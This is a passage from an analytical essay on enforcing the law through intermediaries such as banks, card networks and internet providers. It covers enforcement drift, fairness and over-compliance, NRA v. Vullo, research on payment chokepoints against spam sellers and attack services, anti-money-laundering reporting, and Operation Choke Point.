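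Van Loo adds that drift toward easy targets could reinforce itself. If private firms do the policing, agencies may lose expertise and Congress may give them less money, which would leave them even less able to pursue wrongdoers directly. Regulators may also come to prefer industries with a few large companies, because such companies are easier to use as enforcers, even though competition law is supposed to discourage that concentration. He presents these risks as possibilities and has not measured them.

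### New uses for an existing chokepoint

Once a government has set up a chokepoint, using it again takes little extra work. The government has already identified the firms, established its authority over them and made them build a way to refuse customers or block content. A card company that can refuse a list of cigarette sellers can do the same with a list of any other sellers. Officials with a new problem may therefore turn to the existing chokepoint before asking whether it suits the problem.

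Cohen (2021) observes in *Closed Circuits* that the ability to interrupt information flows can serve a variety of interests. Both governments and digital content providers have tried to make network intermediaries block material, and the intermediaries have responded in ways that strengthen their own authority. Goldsmith also noted in 1998 that parents, businesses and governments all wanted filtering technology, but he took this demand as a reason to expect control to succeed.

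The justification for blocking payments may be weaker when the block is reused for other offences. A government may have had good grounds for blocking payments for one serious crime whose perpetrators it couldn't find. Those grounds don't apply to a minor offence, or to one whose perpetrators live nearby and can pay a fine. The block may also be less effective, because some wrongdoers don't need card payments.

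### Telling drift from efficient choice

Choosing reachable targets can be the right decision for an agency with a fixed budget. In the invented example, suppose 10 units of harm pass through each intermediary and 9 of them move elsewhere when it closes its service. If only 7 moved, each win would prevent 3 units, and the 54 wins would prevent 162, more than the 120 from pursuing originators. Intermediaries would also be the better targets if the chance of beating an originator were 5 percent instead of 20, because ten such cases would then prevent 30 units on average, fewer than the 54 from pursuing intermediaries. The agency reports the same 54 wins in each case, so an outsider who sees only its list of defendants can't tell good judgement from drift.

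Van Loo similarly argues that lobbying may stop Congress from ever funding enough inspectors to supervise thousands of small contractors, which would leave a choice between flawed private policing and no direct oversight. This is a good answer to anyone who compares intermediaries with an ideal agency, but Van Loo takes the budget as given. If reliance on private enforcers is one reason the budget stays small, the government is partly responsible for having only those two options.

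Three signs would help to distinguish the two.

**The targeting persists though harm does not fall.** Harm should be measured by what victims suffer, such as money lost to fraud, rather than by accounts closed or calls blocked. A flat trend isn't conclusive, because harm might have risen without the enforcement, so the comparison should be with similar frauds that don't use the blocked service. An agency that merely underestimated displacement will change its approach when it sees the result, while one that is drifting will continue because its enforcement actions still succeed.

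**Officials extend the chokepoint to unrelated aims.** This can be sensible, since two different crimes may depend on the same payment service. It becomes suspicious when officials extend a block without showing that the new harm is serious, that they cannot reach the people behind it, and that those people have no easy substitute for what is blocked.

**Action against primary wrongdoers declines.** Staff time and investigations opened are better evidence of this than case totals, given the mix of cases in the SEC's totals. A decline might mean that there are fewer wrongdoers or that the whole agency's budget has been cut. Drift is the more likely explanation if harm remains steady, spending on intermediaries grows and nobody follows up the leads that intermediaries supply. Regulators can enlist private firms and still pursue primary wrongdoers themselves. The Food and Drug Administration,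 for example, requires drug companies to audit their contractors, but it also inspects those contractors and brings cases against them.

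## The case for holding the wrongdoer, not the intermediary, to account

Some critics would object to penalising an intermediary even if they accepted that doing so prevents more harm than anything else an agency could do with its budget. They think the intermediary and its lawful customers have claims of their own, which a benefit to the public does not cancel.

### Paying for someone else's choice

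A taxi driver takes a passenger to the station for $15. The passenger has just burgled a house, and nobody ever finds him. If the city fined the driver $5,000, other drivers would look harder at their passengers, and some burglars might have trouble getting away. But the driver could fairly complain that he had no reason to think he was doing anything wrong, and that the city was making him pay to change other people's behaviour.

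Alzola (2017) argues in *Beware of the Watchdog* that gatekeeper liability, which people usually defend by its results, can be unfair to auditors and other professionals as well as counterproductive. On this account, a gatekeeper's duty depends on someone else's duty, such as a company's duty not to defraud its investors, and arises only when that party fails in it. Enforcing the gatekeeper's duty is therefore a second-best solution. It also rests on the assumption that direct deterrence doesn't work, so a government that has barely tried to catch the wrongdoer has a weak case for holding the gatekeeper liable.

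Alzola examines the argument that anyone who can frustrate bad behaviour ought to do so. Taken literally, this would cover the taxi driver, the shop that sold the burglar his gloves and the neighbour who didn't look out of the window. Calabresi's least-cost avoider test has the same problem, because it doesn't depend on blame. To justify choosing the driver, the city needs a further reason, such as carelessness, control over the passenger or a share of the proceeds.

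Boatright (2007), in *Reluctant Guardians*, replies that cost effectiveness is itself the right moral principle. He imagines investors choosing how to protect themselves from fraud, knowing that they will pay for the gatekeepers' work and benefit from it. Investors who would have agreed to an arrangement can hardly call it unfair. But this argument depends on the same people paying and benefiting. When a bank closes lawful accounts to keep fraudsters out, the customers who lose them bear much of the burden, while most of the protection goes to other people.

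A better reply is to tie the penalty to fault. If the driver had watched his passenger climb out of a window with a television and then helped him load it, a fine would punish the driver's own conduct. So would a fine for ignoring a rule that drivers must record each trip, although the city would have to justify the rule. *Beyond Gatekeeping* (Thompson, 2015) proposes something similar for internet companies, which would be judged by their reasoning in making a decision rather than by its outcome. The intermediary's control over others matters too. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that courts should treat surveillance tools and online platforms as stronger evidence of liability, because they let a company control what others do.

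These replies largely answer the fairness objection where a firm has been careless or has broken a reasonable rule, but they don't justify penalising a firm that took every step the law required.

This conclusion is harder to defend when the wrongdoer has vanished. Someone who did not choose the harm must then bear the loss, and the victim usually has less connection with the wrong than the firm that took the wrongdoer's money. In *Power Without Responsibility*, Tushnet (2008) complains that American internet law favours access providers over both speakers and the people whom speech harms. This is a good argument for compensating victims, but a poor one for penalties that go to the state, such as the $1 million that Lingo paid to the Treasury rather than to the voters who received the calls.

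Compensating victims can also conflict with scaling liability to fault. Suppose an auditor's carelessness accounts for 10 percent of a $100 million fraud. The European Commission has recommended limiting an auditor's liability to its own contribution to the damage, as Alzola notes, so this auditor would pay $10 million. If the fraudster is bankrupt, the investors lose the other $90 million. Making the auditor pay the full amount would help them, but the auditor would then be paying the fraudster's share. A compulsory insurance scheme or public fund could cover the investors' losses instead, but someone would have to agree to finance it.

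### Why a firm drops 999 lawful customers

A rule can be fair to the intermediary and still treat its customers badly. A payment firm might earn $200 a year from each customer in some line of business. If one customer in 1,000 is illicit, the firm can't tell which, and it must pay $1 million for each illicit customer it serves, its expected loss is $1,000 per customer. That is five times what it earns, so it would drop the whole line of business, turning away 999 lawful customers for each illicit one.

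That might be the right result. Suppose the illicit customer would have done $1 million of harm, and each lawful customer loses only $100 by moving to a slightly worse service. The firm and its customers together then give up about $300,000 to prevent $1 million of harm. But the firm would make the same decision if the service were worth $5,000 to each customer, because it compares the penalty with its own $200 and has no financial reason to consider what its customers lose. In that case, the lawful customers would lose almost $5 million to prevent the same harm.

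*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) describes the same incentive among internet companies. One more customer brings in little revenue, so dropping a controversial website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer to defend it. If the legal risk is unclear, a cautious company may drop the site even when the expected loss from keeping it is no greater than the expected gain. Other websites that depend on the company then avoid risky material, and even links to it, to keep their own connections.

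Kreimer cites Pennsylvania, where officials demanded that internet providers block about 400 web addresses that allegedly contained child pornography. A federal court found in 2004 that the providers had also blocked around 1.2 million innocent sites, or 3,000 for each target. Providers often find it easier to block a whole group of sites than a single page. Kreimer was one of the lawyers who challenged the state's law, but the figure comes from the court. It doesn't measure how many people wanted to visit the blocked sites.

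Auditing shows hints of a similar problem. Alzola cites a member of the board that oversees American auditors, who said that some small public companies were finding it harder to hire or keep one of the four largest audit firms. This came after Congress passed stricter rules in response to the Enron scandal, though auditors could have had other reasons for preferring large clients. Studies of bank account closures offer better evidence on how many lawful customers lose service.

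Defenders of intermediary liability have suggested that the market will limit over-compliance. In one version of this argument, from Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, customers leave a provider that blocks too much. Kreimer answers that students and employees often use a connection that someone else chose, and that leaving may mean giving up an email address. Customers also can't object to blocking they don't know about.

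The other market reply is that the provider will charge risky customers more instead of dropping them. This mostly fails too. The payment firm would have to raise its price from $200 to $1,000. If half the lawful customers refused to pay and the illicit one stayed, about one customer in 500 would now be illicit. The expected loss per customer would double to roughly $2,000 and the price would have to rise again, a process economists call adverse selection. Search engines have no price to raise, because they charge neither the searchers nor the sites they list. Lichtman and Posner suggested that a subsidy could offset whatever harm remained, but Kreimer doubts that any government would set one accurately.

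A safe harbour, which protects a firm from the penalty if it follows set steps, works much better. Suppose a $150 check on each customer would catch nine out of ten illicit ones. Without a safe harbour, the firm still faces an expected loss of $100 per customer from those it misses. Together with the cost of the check, this means it would lose $50 on each customer, so it drops the class anyway. With a safe harbour, it earns $50 per customer and keeps them. Even if the check wrongly flagged 2 percent of lawful customers, about 20 would lose service instead of 999.

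A smaller penalty could produce the same behaviour without a safe harbour, but only if the regulator chose the amount well. With a penalty below about $167,000, the firm would serve everyone without checking, and above $500,000 it would serve nobody. With the safe harbour, any penalty above $150,000 makes the firm check and keep serving the class, so the regulator needs to know less. The safe harbour still depends on finding a check that works and costs less than the customer is worth to the firm. Otherwise the firm will either stop serving the class or run a cheap check that protects the firm without helping victims.

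### Losing service without a hearing

Before the state punishes a speaker, it normally has to tell him what he is accused of, produce evidence and let him respond. A private firm that closes his account may not have to do any of this. Kreimer points out that nobody coordinates or reviews private blocking, and that often neither the speaker nor the audience knows that a message failed to arrive.

Targeting intermediaries gives governments a way to control speech with fewer safeguards. *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (Balkin, 2014) distinguishes "old-school" regulation, which uses criminal penalties, damages and court orders against speakers and publishers, from "new-school" regulation, which uses the digital infrastructure that carries their speech. Copyright notices can lead to what lawyers call collateral censorship, in which a firm silences someone else to protect itself from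 liability.

In the United States, speakers have few or no legal rights when platforms remove their posts, according to Keller's *Who Do You Sue*. Courts have consistently rejected claims like the one the conservative commentator Dennis Prager brought against YouTube for limiting access to his videos. Some courts have said that forcing a platform to carry a post would violate the platform's own right to free speech. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects that constitutional speech rights will continue to benefit mainly digital companies when their interests conflict with those of their users.

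Legislators could require firms to give reasons and hear appeals. In the payment example, suppose a customer sends business records that reduce the chance she is illicit from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The firm's expected loss from serving her falls to $100. It gains by taking her back if hearing the appeal costs less than the $100 it would still make from her. An appeal that needs an hour of a lawyer's time would cost the firm more than it could gain, however strong her evidence.

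An appeal to the firm itself is only a partial answer, because the firm is penalized if it wrongly keeps a customer but usually not if it wrongly drops one. An outside body could correct this if its decision also protected the firm from the penalty. Tushnet suggests considering ways to deter intermediaries from interfering with lawful speech, and believes the Constitution leaves Congress broad freedom to do so. Customers can't appeal if they never learn what happened, so they have to be notified first.

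### Officials who work through the firm

A speaker does have a constitutional claim if a government official coerced the company. The leading case involved the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group that offered its members insurance through companies regulated by New York's Department of Financial Services. In 2017 the department found that one policy illegally covered intentional crimes committed with a gun. In February 2018, after a gunman killed seventeen people at a school in Parkland, Florida, the department's head, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA, she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

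Two months later Vullo sent letters encouraging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies eventually admitted breaking insurance law and paid multimillion-dollar fines. They also agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, including lawful ones.

The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether a company could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant factors include the official's powers, the words used and the company's reaction. Officials may still criticise a group and enforce the law against it, but they may not use their powers selectively to suppress its speech. The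 Court reached this conclusion even though some of the insurance was illegal and selling insurance is not itself speech.

The NRA still lost its claim for damages. When the case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the court granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful (*Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo*, 2025). Earlier rulings had protected speakers and those who carry their speech, such as book distributors and billboard companies, but the insurers were only the NRA's business partners. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). An official who did the same thing today would have more trouble claiming immunity, because the 2024 ruling covers business partners.

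A federal court in Illinois reached a similar result in a case about tracking Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. According to the complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*, Apple removed an app called Eyes Up in October 2025, and Facebook disabled a group reporting ICE sightings soon afterwards. Attorney General Pamela Bondi publicly claimed credit for both. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* reports that the judge granted a preliminary injunction in April 2026, after finding that the plaintiffs would probably win. The order forbids the officials from pressuring Facebook, even informally, to suppress the group.

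Bondi's boasts made coercion unusually easy to prove. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) contrasts the case with *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which the Supreme Court found too little evidence of coercion to give the plaintiffs standing to sue. An official who makes a private phone call and never mentions it will usually leave even less evidence. Winning the case may not restore the service. Goldman's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) notes that the judge cannot make Facebook or Apple bring back the group or the app, and the government has already kept them offline for months.

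The Vullo rule also protects only speech. If a regulator dislikes a lawful lender's prices and quietly persuades a bank to drop the lender, the lender would need some other legal claim. And the rule does not prevent a legislature from openly making intermediaries liable for fraud.

*Orwell's Armchair* (Bambauer, 2012) argues that if the government is going to block material at all, open censorship laws are better than indirect pressure. People can at least read a statute and challenge it. But Pennsylvania had a statute with a procedure for obtaining court orders, and internet providers still complied with all but one of the state's roughly 400 requests without waiting for a judge. When one provider insisted on an order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that, in Kreimer's words, was "effectively accusing" it of aiding and abetting paedophilia.

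## Payments for spam-advertised goods: does a closed chokepoint stop the harm or move it?

Mann and Belzley expected illegal sellers to struggle without card payments. Computer scientists later checked this by buying goods advertised in spam, tracing the banks that received the money, and watching what the sellers did when those banks dropped them.

### The links behind a spam email

Around 2010, the people who sent spam for pills, fake watches and pirated software usually worked on commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. They worked for an affiliate programme, a business that ran the online shops, collected the money and had the goods delivered. To make a sale, the programme needed a domain name bought from a registrar, a computer to host the shop, a supplier, and a bank willing to accept card payments on its behalf.

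*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traces one of these sales from start to finish, through six countries where someone could have tried to block it. In October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent out an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar, a server in China directed visitors to a shop hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was on a machine in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later the tablets arrived from Chennai, India.

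To find the best place to intervene, the team collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam and sorted the shops they were studying into 45 programmes. They then tried to make 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the card records showed that only 13 banks were acting for the sellers.

Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, measured by volume of spam. Registrars were also concentrated, but less so, with one Russian firm, NauNet, having registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. Hosting was more spread out, with just over 10 percent of the web servers at one Romanian company. The 95 percent figure needs some care because it counts emails rather than sales, and a few large programmes accounted for most of the emails. Two of them, RX-Promotion and Mailien, accounted for almost half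 of the spam volume, and both used the same bank in Azerbaijan.

### Replacement cost as the test

Concentration alone did not make NauNet a good target. Levchenko and colleagues also asked how hard each link was to replace. They counted the damage from closing a link as the cost of finding a substitute plus the revenue the seller loses in the meantime. By their test, an intervention is attractive when that damage is large compared with the effort of causing it.

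Spammers could easily replace a lost domain name, since many cost less than a dollar and about 900 accredited registrars sold them. Hosting was also easy to replace. There were thousands of providers, and some that promised to ignore complaints charged as little as $30 a month. Bank accounts were harder to replace because opening one took days or weeks of checks, and the team found no provider that would supply one in under five days. Few of the world's banks would knowingly accept such customers, and only two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, reached most of the Western buyers.

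*Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviews closures of links that were concentrated but easy to replace. After China's domain registry began checking identities and raised its prices tenfold, abusive registrations there practically stopped, but the spammers moved to Russian domains. In November 2008 two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host that served many spam operations. Industry observers measured drops in spam of 50 to 75 percent, but McColo's customers rebuilt their networks within a few weeks.

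A seller can replace a lost domain name in a few minutes for a dollar, but losing a bank account can also cost it the money the bank is holding. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how banks that take risky sellers commonly hold back 10 percent of the sellers' revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers demand refunds. A seller accused of a crime can lose the whole amount. If a programme sold $1 million of pills a month and its bank held back 10 percent for 180 days, the bank would have about $600,000 of the programme's money at any time. If the bank closed the account and kept that money, and the programme needed two weeks to find another bank, it would also lose almost $500,000 in sales.

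The delay also gives enforcers an unusual advantage, because they can identify a seller's new bank with a few test purchases faster than the seller can find another one. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that American card issuers keep a list of banks that served spam-advertised shops and refuse certain kinds of online payment to those banks. The list would resemble Mann and Belzley's "hot list" but name banks instead of sellers.

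The team kept buying for four more months. Many programmes still used the same bank, and most of the others had switched to another of the original 13. Only one new bank appeared, which suggests that sellers had few alternatives. But the three programmes that moved to it had accounted for nearly 59 percent of the spam volume, so by that measure most of the trade had shifted to a bank that was not on the original list. McCoy and colleagues later reported that the old bank had stopped serving such sellers. Its largest customers had found a replacement in the same city. Nobody was yet running a campaign that would have shown what happens when the replacement also stops serving them.

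### What sellers did when banks dropped them

Such campaigns began the following year. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and threatened banks with larger fines for serving illegal sellers. Brand owners and payment companies had also agreed on a faster complaints procedure, in negotiations that involved a White House official. Under it, a brand owner would buy a counterfeit from a website and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to deal with the problem or risk a fine.

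McCoy and colleagues were already placing orders, so they could watch the effects. Over two years they made 429 successful purchases from 40 programmes (25 selling medicines and 15 selling software), and the payments went through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. An account named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days.

A seller could respond by opening new accounts, as PharmCash, a modest-sized pharmacy programme, did. Complaints in November 2011 named its accounts at a bank in Mauritius and another in Georgia. When those disappeared, it opened new ones at the same two banks. It lost those after another round of complaints and moved to two banks in China.

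For every account that fell out of use, the team recorded where its programme next took payment. They separated accounts that had drawn a complaint from those that hadn't:

| Next purchase from the programme | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
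| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful purchase | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Most complaints against pharmacies led to a change of bank. Pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers stopped about twice as often after a complaint, although half of them also found another bank.

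The groups are small. The researchers saw no further purchase after six of the 16 software accounts, compared with about three expected if complaints had made no difference. The accounts without complaints are also an imperfect comparison, because some probably closed under other pressure, such as too many refund claims. A failed purchase may also mean only that the seller had learned to recognise the researchers' orders.

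The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One large manufacturer had complained about every programme it could find and pursued each new account they opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble almost at once. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later he or another member reported that every programme had closed, though at least two had kept their banks by selling only products whose owners had not complained. This protected the manufacturer but did not help other software companies.

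Pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business, and the complaints against them were less comprehensive. They survived, but McCoy and colleagues estimate that in many cases a programme forced to change banks could forfeit more than $1 million in held-back revenue. One advertiser complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm". To screen out test purchases, some pharmacies asked new customers for more proof of identity, which also drove away real customers.

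Sellers also got help from specialist firms. McCoy (2016), in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, describes how these firms kept card payments flowing to counterfeit shops and shared information about suspected investigators. He considered them essential to the shops' continued profits. Such firms weaken the chokepoint because they can spread the work of finding new banks over many sellers, so each seller pays less to replace a bank it has lost.

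Neither team counted the lawful online pharmacies that lost their accounts or paid more for them, though Visa classed all online pharmacies as high-risk. Campaigns to make banks drop other lawful businesses raise the same problem.

### An attack service without PayPal

Bank accounts and test purchases measure harm only indirectly. Better data came from vDOS, a service that customers paid to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Someone hacked vDOS and leaked its records, which listed both payments and attacks. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) found that vDOS earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks.

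In 2015, researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen of these services to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal began closing the accounts and seizing the balances. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, reports that by August 2015 vDOS's monthly income through PayPal had fallen by $12,458, or 44 percent. Its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing about half of the loss. vDOS also tried other card processors, but its income through them shrank from $18,167 in September to $1,700 the following June, probably because those firms discovered what the payments were for. Total revenue fell from a peak of more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000. Attacks fell by 40 percent, from nearly 100,000 a month to just under 60,000.

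vDOS already accepted Bitcoin, so it had a substitute for PayPal from the start. However, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. A chokepoint can therefore hold even when the seller has an easy alternative, provided that the buyers won't use it. This is more likely with casual customers, who might pay a few dollars for an attack but not learn to use a new currency to do it.

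The attack figures come from only one service, vDOS, though. Most of its PayPal customers never returned, and some may have bought attacks elsewhere. The researchers had no similar service that kept its PayPal account to compare with vDOS, and they described the fall only as correlated with the loss of PayPal.

vDOS also stayed in business despite PayPal's campaign, with very low costs and revenue of $20,000 a month. It closed in September 2016, after the leak, when police arrested two 18-year-old Israelis within hours of KrebsOnSecurity naming them as its owners.

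PayPal had less success against another fraud, in which people sell sexual images while posing as the women in them. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) reports that account closures led sellers to use gift cards, but PayPal remained one of their most popular ways to get paid. Closing accounts does little if the payment firm cannot find enough of them.

### Whether the effect lasts

The payment studies show that sellers lost sales and had to spend more to stay in business. They don't show that fewer people were selling counterfeits or attacks several years later. Later measurements suggest that the trade in attacks, at least, recovered.

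Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), studied the market after it had moved from cards to cryptocurrency. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains, which took about half the working attack services offline. More than half the seized sites returned, typically within a day. The authorities seized 13 more domains in May 2023, and all the affected services were back within a few days. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, and the second made little difference. Neither effect lasted longer than about six weeks.

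Levchenko and colleagues' test would have predicted a quick recovery, since a domain name is cheap to replace, but not that the returning sites would have 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks recovered anyway, so many of the missing visitors had presumably found other services. Some of the customers vDOS lost may have done the same, in which case its 40 percent fall overstates how many attacks PayPal prevented.

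These seizures show that a seller's lost business can be a poor guide to total harm, though they didn't test a payment chokepoint, and counterfeit pills may be harder to sell for cryptocurrency than attacks are. A survey of online crime, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found that crime had moved online over the previous decade without falling overall. It recommended spending less on defences such as antivirus software and more on catching offenders, and noted that governments were especially bad at prosecuting people who run services for other criminals.

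Britain's National Crime Agency tried warning customers instead. From December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for attack services that using one was a crime. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

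## Banks: how many lawful customers are cut off?

Regulators, congressional committees and reporters have all tried to count the lawful customers whom American banks turn away, but nobody has a reliable total. One of several reasons banks refuse people is that they fear penalties for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, which exist to stop criminals from passing off illegal income as lawful.

### What a bank must do

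Most of American banks' anti-money-laundering duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers.

1. The bank verifies the company's identity and finds out who owns or controls it.
2. It monitors the company's payments for anything that doesn't fit the business, such as a run of transfers to a country where the company has no suppliers.
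3. If the company deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if nothing about the deposit looks odd.
4. If a payment does look suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It may not tell the company that this report exists.
5. Regulators examine the bank's whole programme and can penalise it for lapses.

The penalties can be large. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists cases against TD Bank, the cash-transport firm Brink's and a California card club that together brought in more than $1.3 billion. In August 2026 the agency fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second penalty against that firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

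These penalties encourage banks to file reports on weak evidence. Suppose a report costs $100 in staff time and failing to report a launderer would cost the bank $1 million. Filing is then cheaper than the expected penalty whenever the chance of laundering is above one in 10,000, so the bank could sensibly file thousands of reports on innocent customers for each launderer it catches.

### What the reports produce

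Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. FinCEN publishes the share of investigations in which reports appear, but not the share of reports that anyone acted on, which would make the reporting look less useful.

The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators searched the reports in 94 percent of their cases. In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, at least one report named the main suspect. But two-thirds of the main suspects had a currency transaction report, which anyone who banks a lot of cash will generate. A more telling figure is the 11.7 percent of investigations that began with a report. About nine in ten of those, or roughly one in ten of all investigations, began with a suspicious activity report.

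The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) linked reports to 47.6 percent of its active organised drug cases and 15.1 percent of its international terrorism cases. In the five programmes for which FinCEN gives figures, about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4 percent, named someone the FBI was investigating. That understates their value, because other agencies use the reports and a report may become useful years later. In a survey of about 1,400 users of the database, 86 percent said it had helped to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN acknowledges that the response rate was low and that it didn't check whether people who didn't respond differed from those who did.

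Estimates of the money recovered have similar problems. Tax cases in which a report named the main suspect led to average seizures of $799 million a year between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, and courts ordered the permanent forfeiture of $454 million. Most of those investigations probably started some other way, so the whole sum can't be attributed to the reports. FinCEN also doesn't compare that sum with any estimate of the criminal money passing through banks. Its programme for recovering stolen transfers has clearer results, because investigators start with a known theft and a particular payment to trace. In fiscal year 2025 victims and their banks reported $362.6 million stolen, FinCEN's partners froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims.

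The cost to banks is even harder to establish, because FinCEN's review doesn't total it. Gadinis, in *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, notes that JPMorgan hired 8,000 people for this work in 2014, after a $2.6 billion penalty for failing to spot Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. That is about seven times the figure Van Loo gives for the FTC's entire staff, but it was an exceptional year at one very large bank. FinCEN estimates $10 billion in savings from its recent deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. That figure covers only the burden removed and gives little indication of how much remains.

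Some reports are a formality. Marijuana is legal in many states but not under federal law, so banks routinely file reports on marijuana businesses. About 80 percent of these filings flag nothing suspicious beyond the customer's trade, and another 13 percent record that the bank has dropped the customer (The Marijuana Herald, *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*, 2025).

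Even a well-founded suspicious activity report may not stop money laundering. In *Lessons from the FinCEN Files*, Flowers (2021) discusses more than 2,100 such reports leaked to journalists. Flowers argues that the rules have often failed to prevent laundering, and favors expanding banks' criminal liability. But the leaked reports are a tiny, unrepresentative sample, so they can't show how often the system fails.

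### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Regulators are now trying to make the duties less mechanical. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule under which a bank with a properly established programme would face certain penalties only for the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, aimed at "significant or systemic" failures. Neither was final by late October. The proposals resemble a safe harbour, which should reduce over-compliance, but only if banks trust examiners to forgive small mistakes. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out.

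In September 2026 the agencies also reminded banks that the secrecy rule covers only the suspicious activity report itself. A bank may tell a customer that it closed an account over suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from. An honest importer could then explain an odd payment, but the statement doesn't require banks to ask.

In August 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, but banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. A proposal of November 17 would spare banks from repeating the check for every new account but would specify what they must learn about each owner, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

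### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, the best-known American attempt to fight fraud through banks. A fraudulent merchant that takes money from people's bank accounts needs a bank to process the withdrawals, and often reaches one through a payment processor that serves many merchants. When customers dispute an unusual number of withdrawals, the bank has reason to suspect fraud. The department reasoned that it could cut off many frauds at once by pursuing banks that ignored such signs, using a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting banks. It issued 60 subpoenas that year, 20 of them to banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015).

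The FDIC had separately published a list of trades it associated with high-risk activity. The list included Ponzi schemes and illegal cable boxes alongside ammunition, fireworks, coin dealers, dating services, payday loans, pornography and money transfer networks. A bank that saw both the subpoenas and its supervisor's list could easily conclude that it was safest to drop every customer in the listed trades.

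Fifth Third and Capital One closed payday lenders' accounts, and Justice Department officials told the attorney general that banks were leaving high-risk lines of business. A trade group for payday lenders and check cashers surveyed its members, who said they had lost 14 of 61 banking relationships since November 2013. The survey was small, its respondents had a grievance, and it doesn't establish why each bank ended the relationship.

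Defenders of the operation could point to real fraud. The department accused Commerce West, a Californian bank, of letting a processor take millions of dollars in unauthorised withdrawals. One of the merchants had charged hundreds of thousands of people for a payday-loan referral they never agreed to. Other banks had warned Commerce West, but it didn't stop the withdrawals or file a suspicious activity report. It settled for $4.9 million in 2015. Four Oaks Bank, which settled in 2014, served a processor whose merchants were 97 percent internet payday lenders. The department said such lenders often charged annual rates of 400 to 1,800 percent, far above most states' legal limits. This evidence suggests that some of the payday lenders that lost service were not operating lawfully.

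American Banker's *Justice Department's Controversial Probe Hits Its Own Choke Point* reports that banks dropped merchants with dubious practices in the operation's first months, but that the department had by then issued more than 50 subpoenas and filed only one lawsuit against a bank. It adds that the argument over side effects had displaced any evaluation of whether the operation was achieving its purpose. Without a measure of fraud losses before and after, we can't tell whether scammers lost access to victims' accounts or found other banks.

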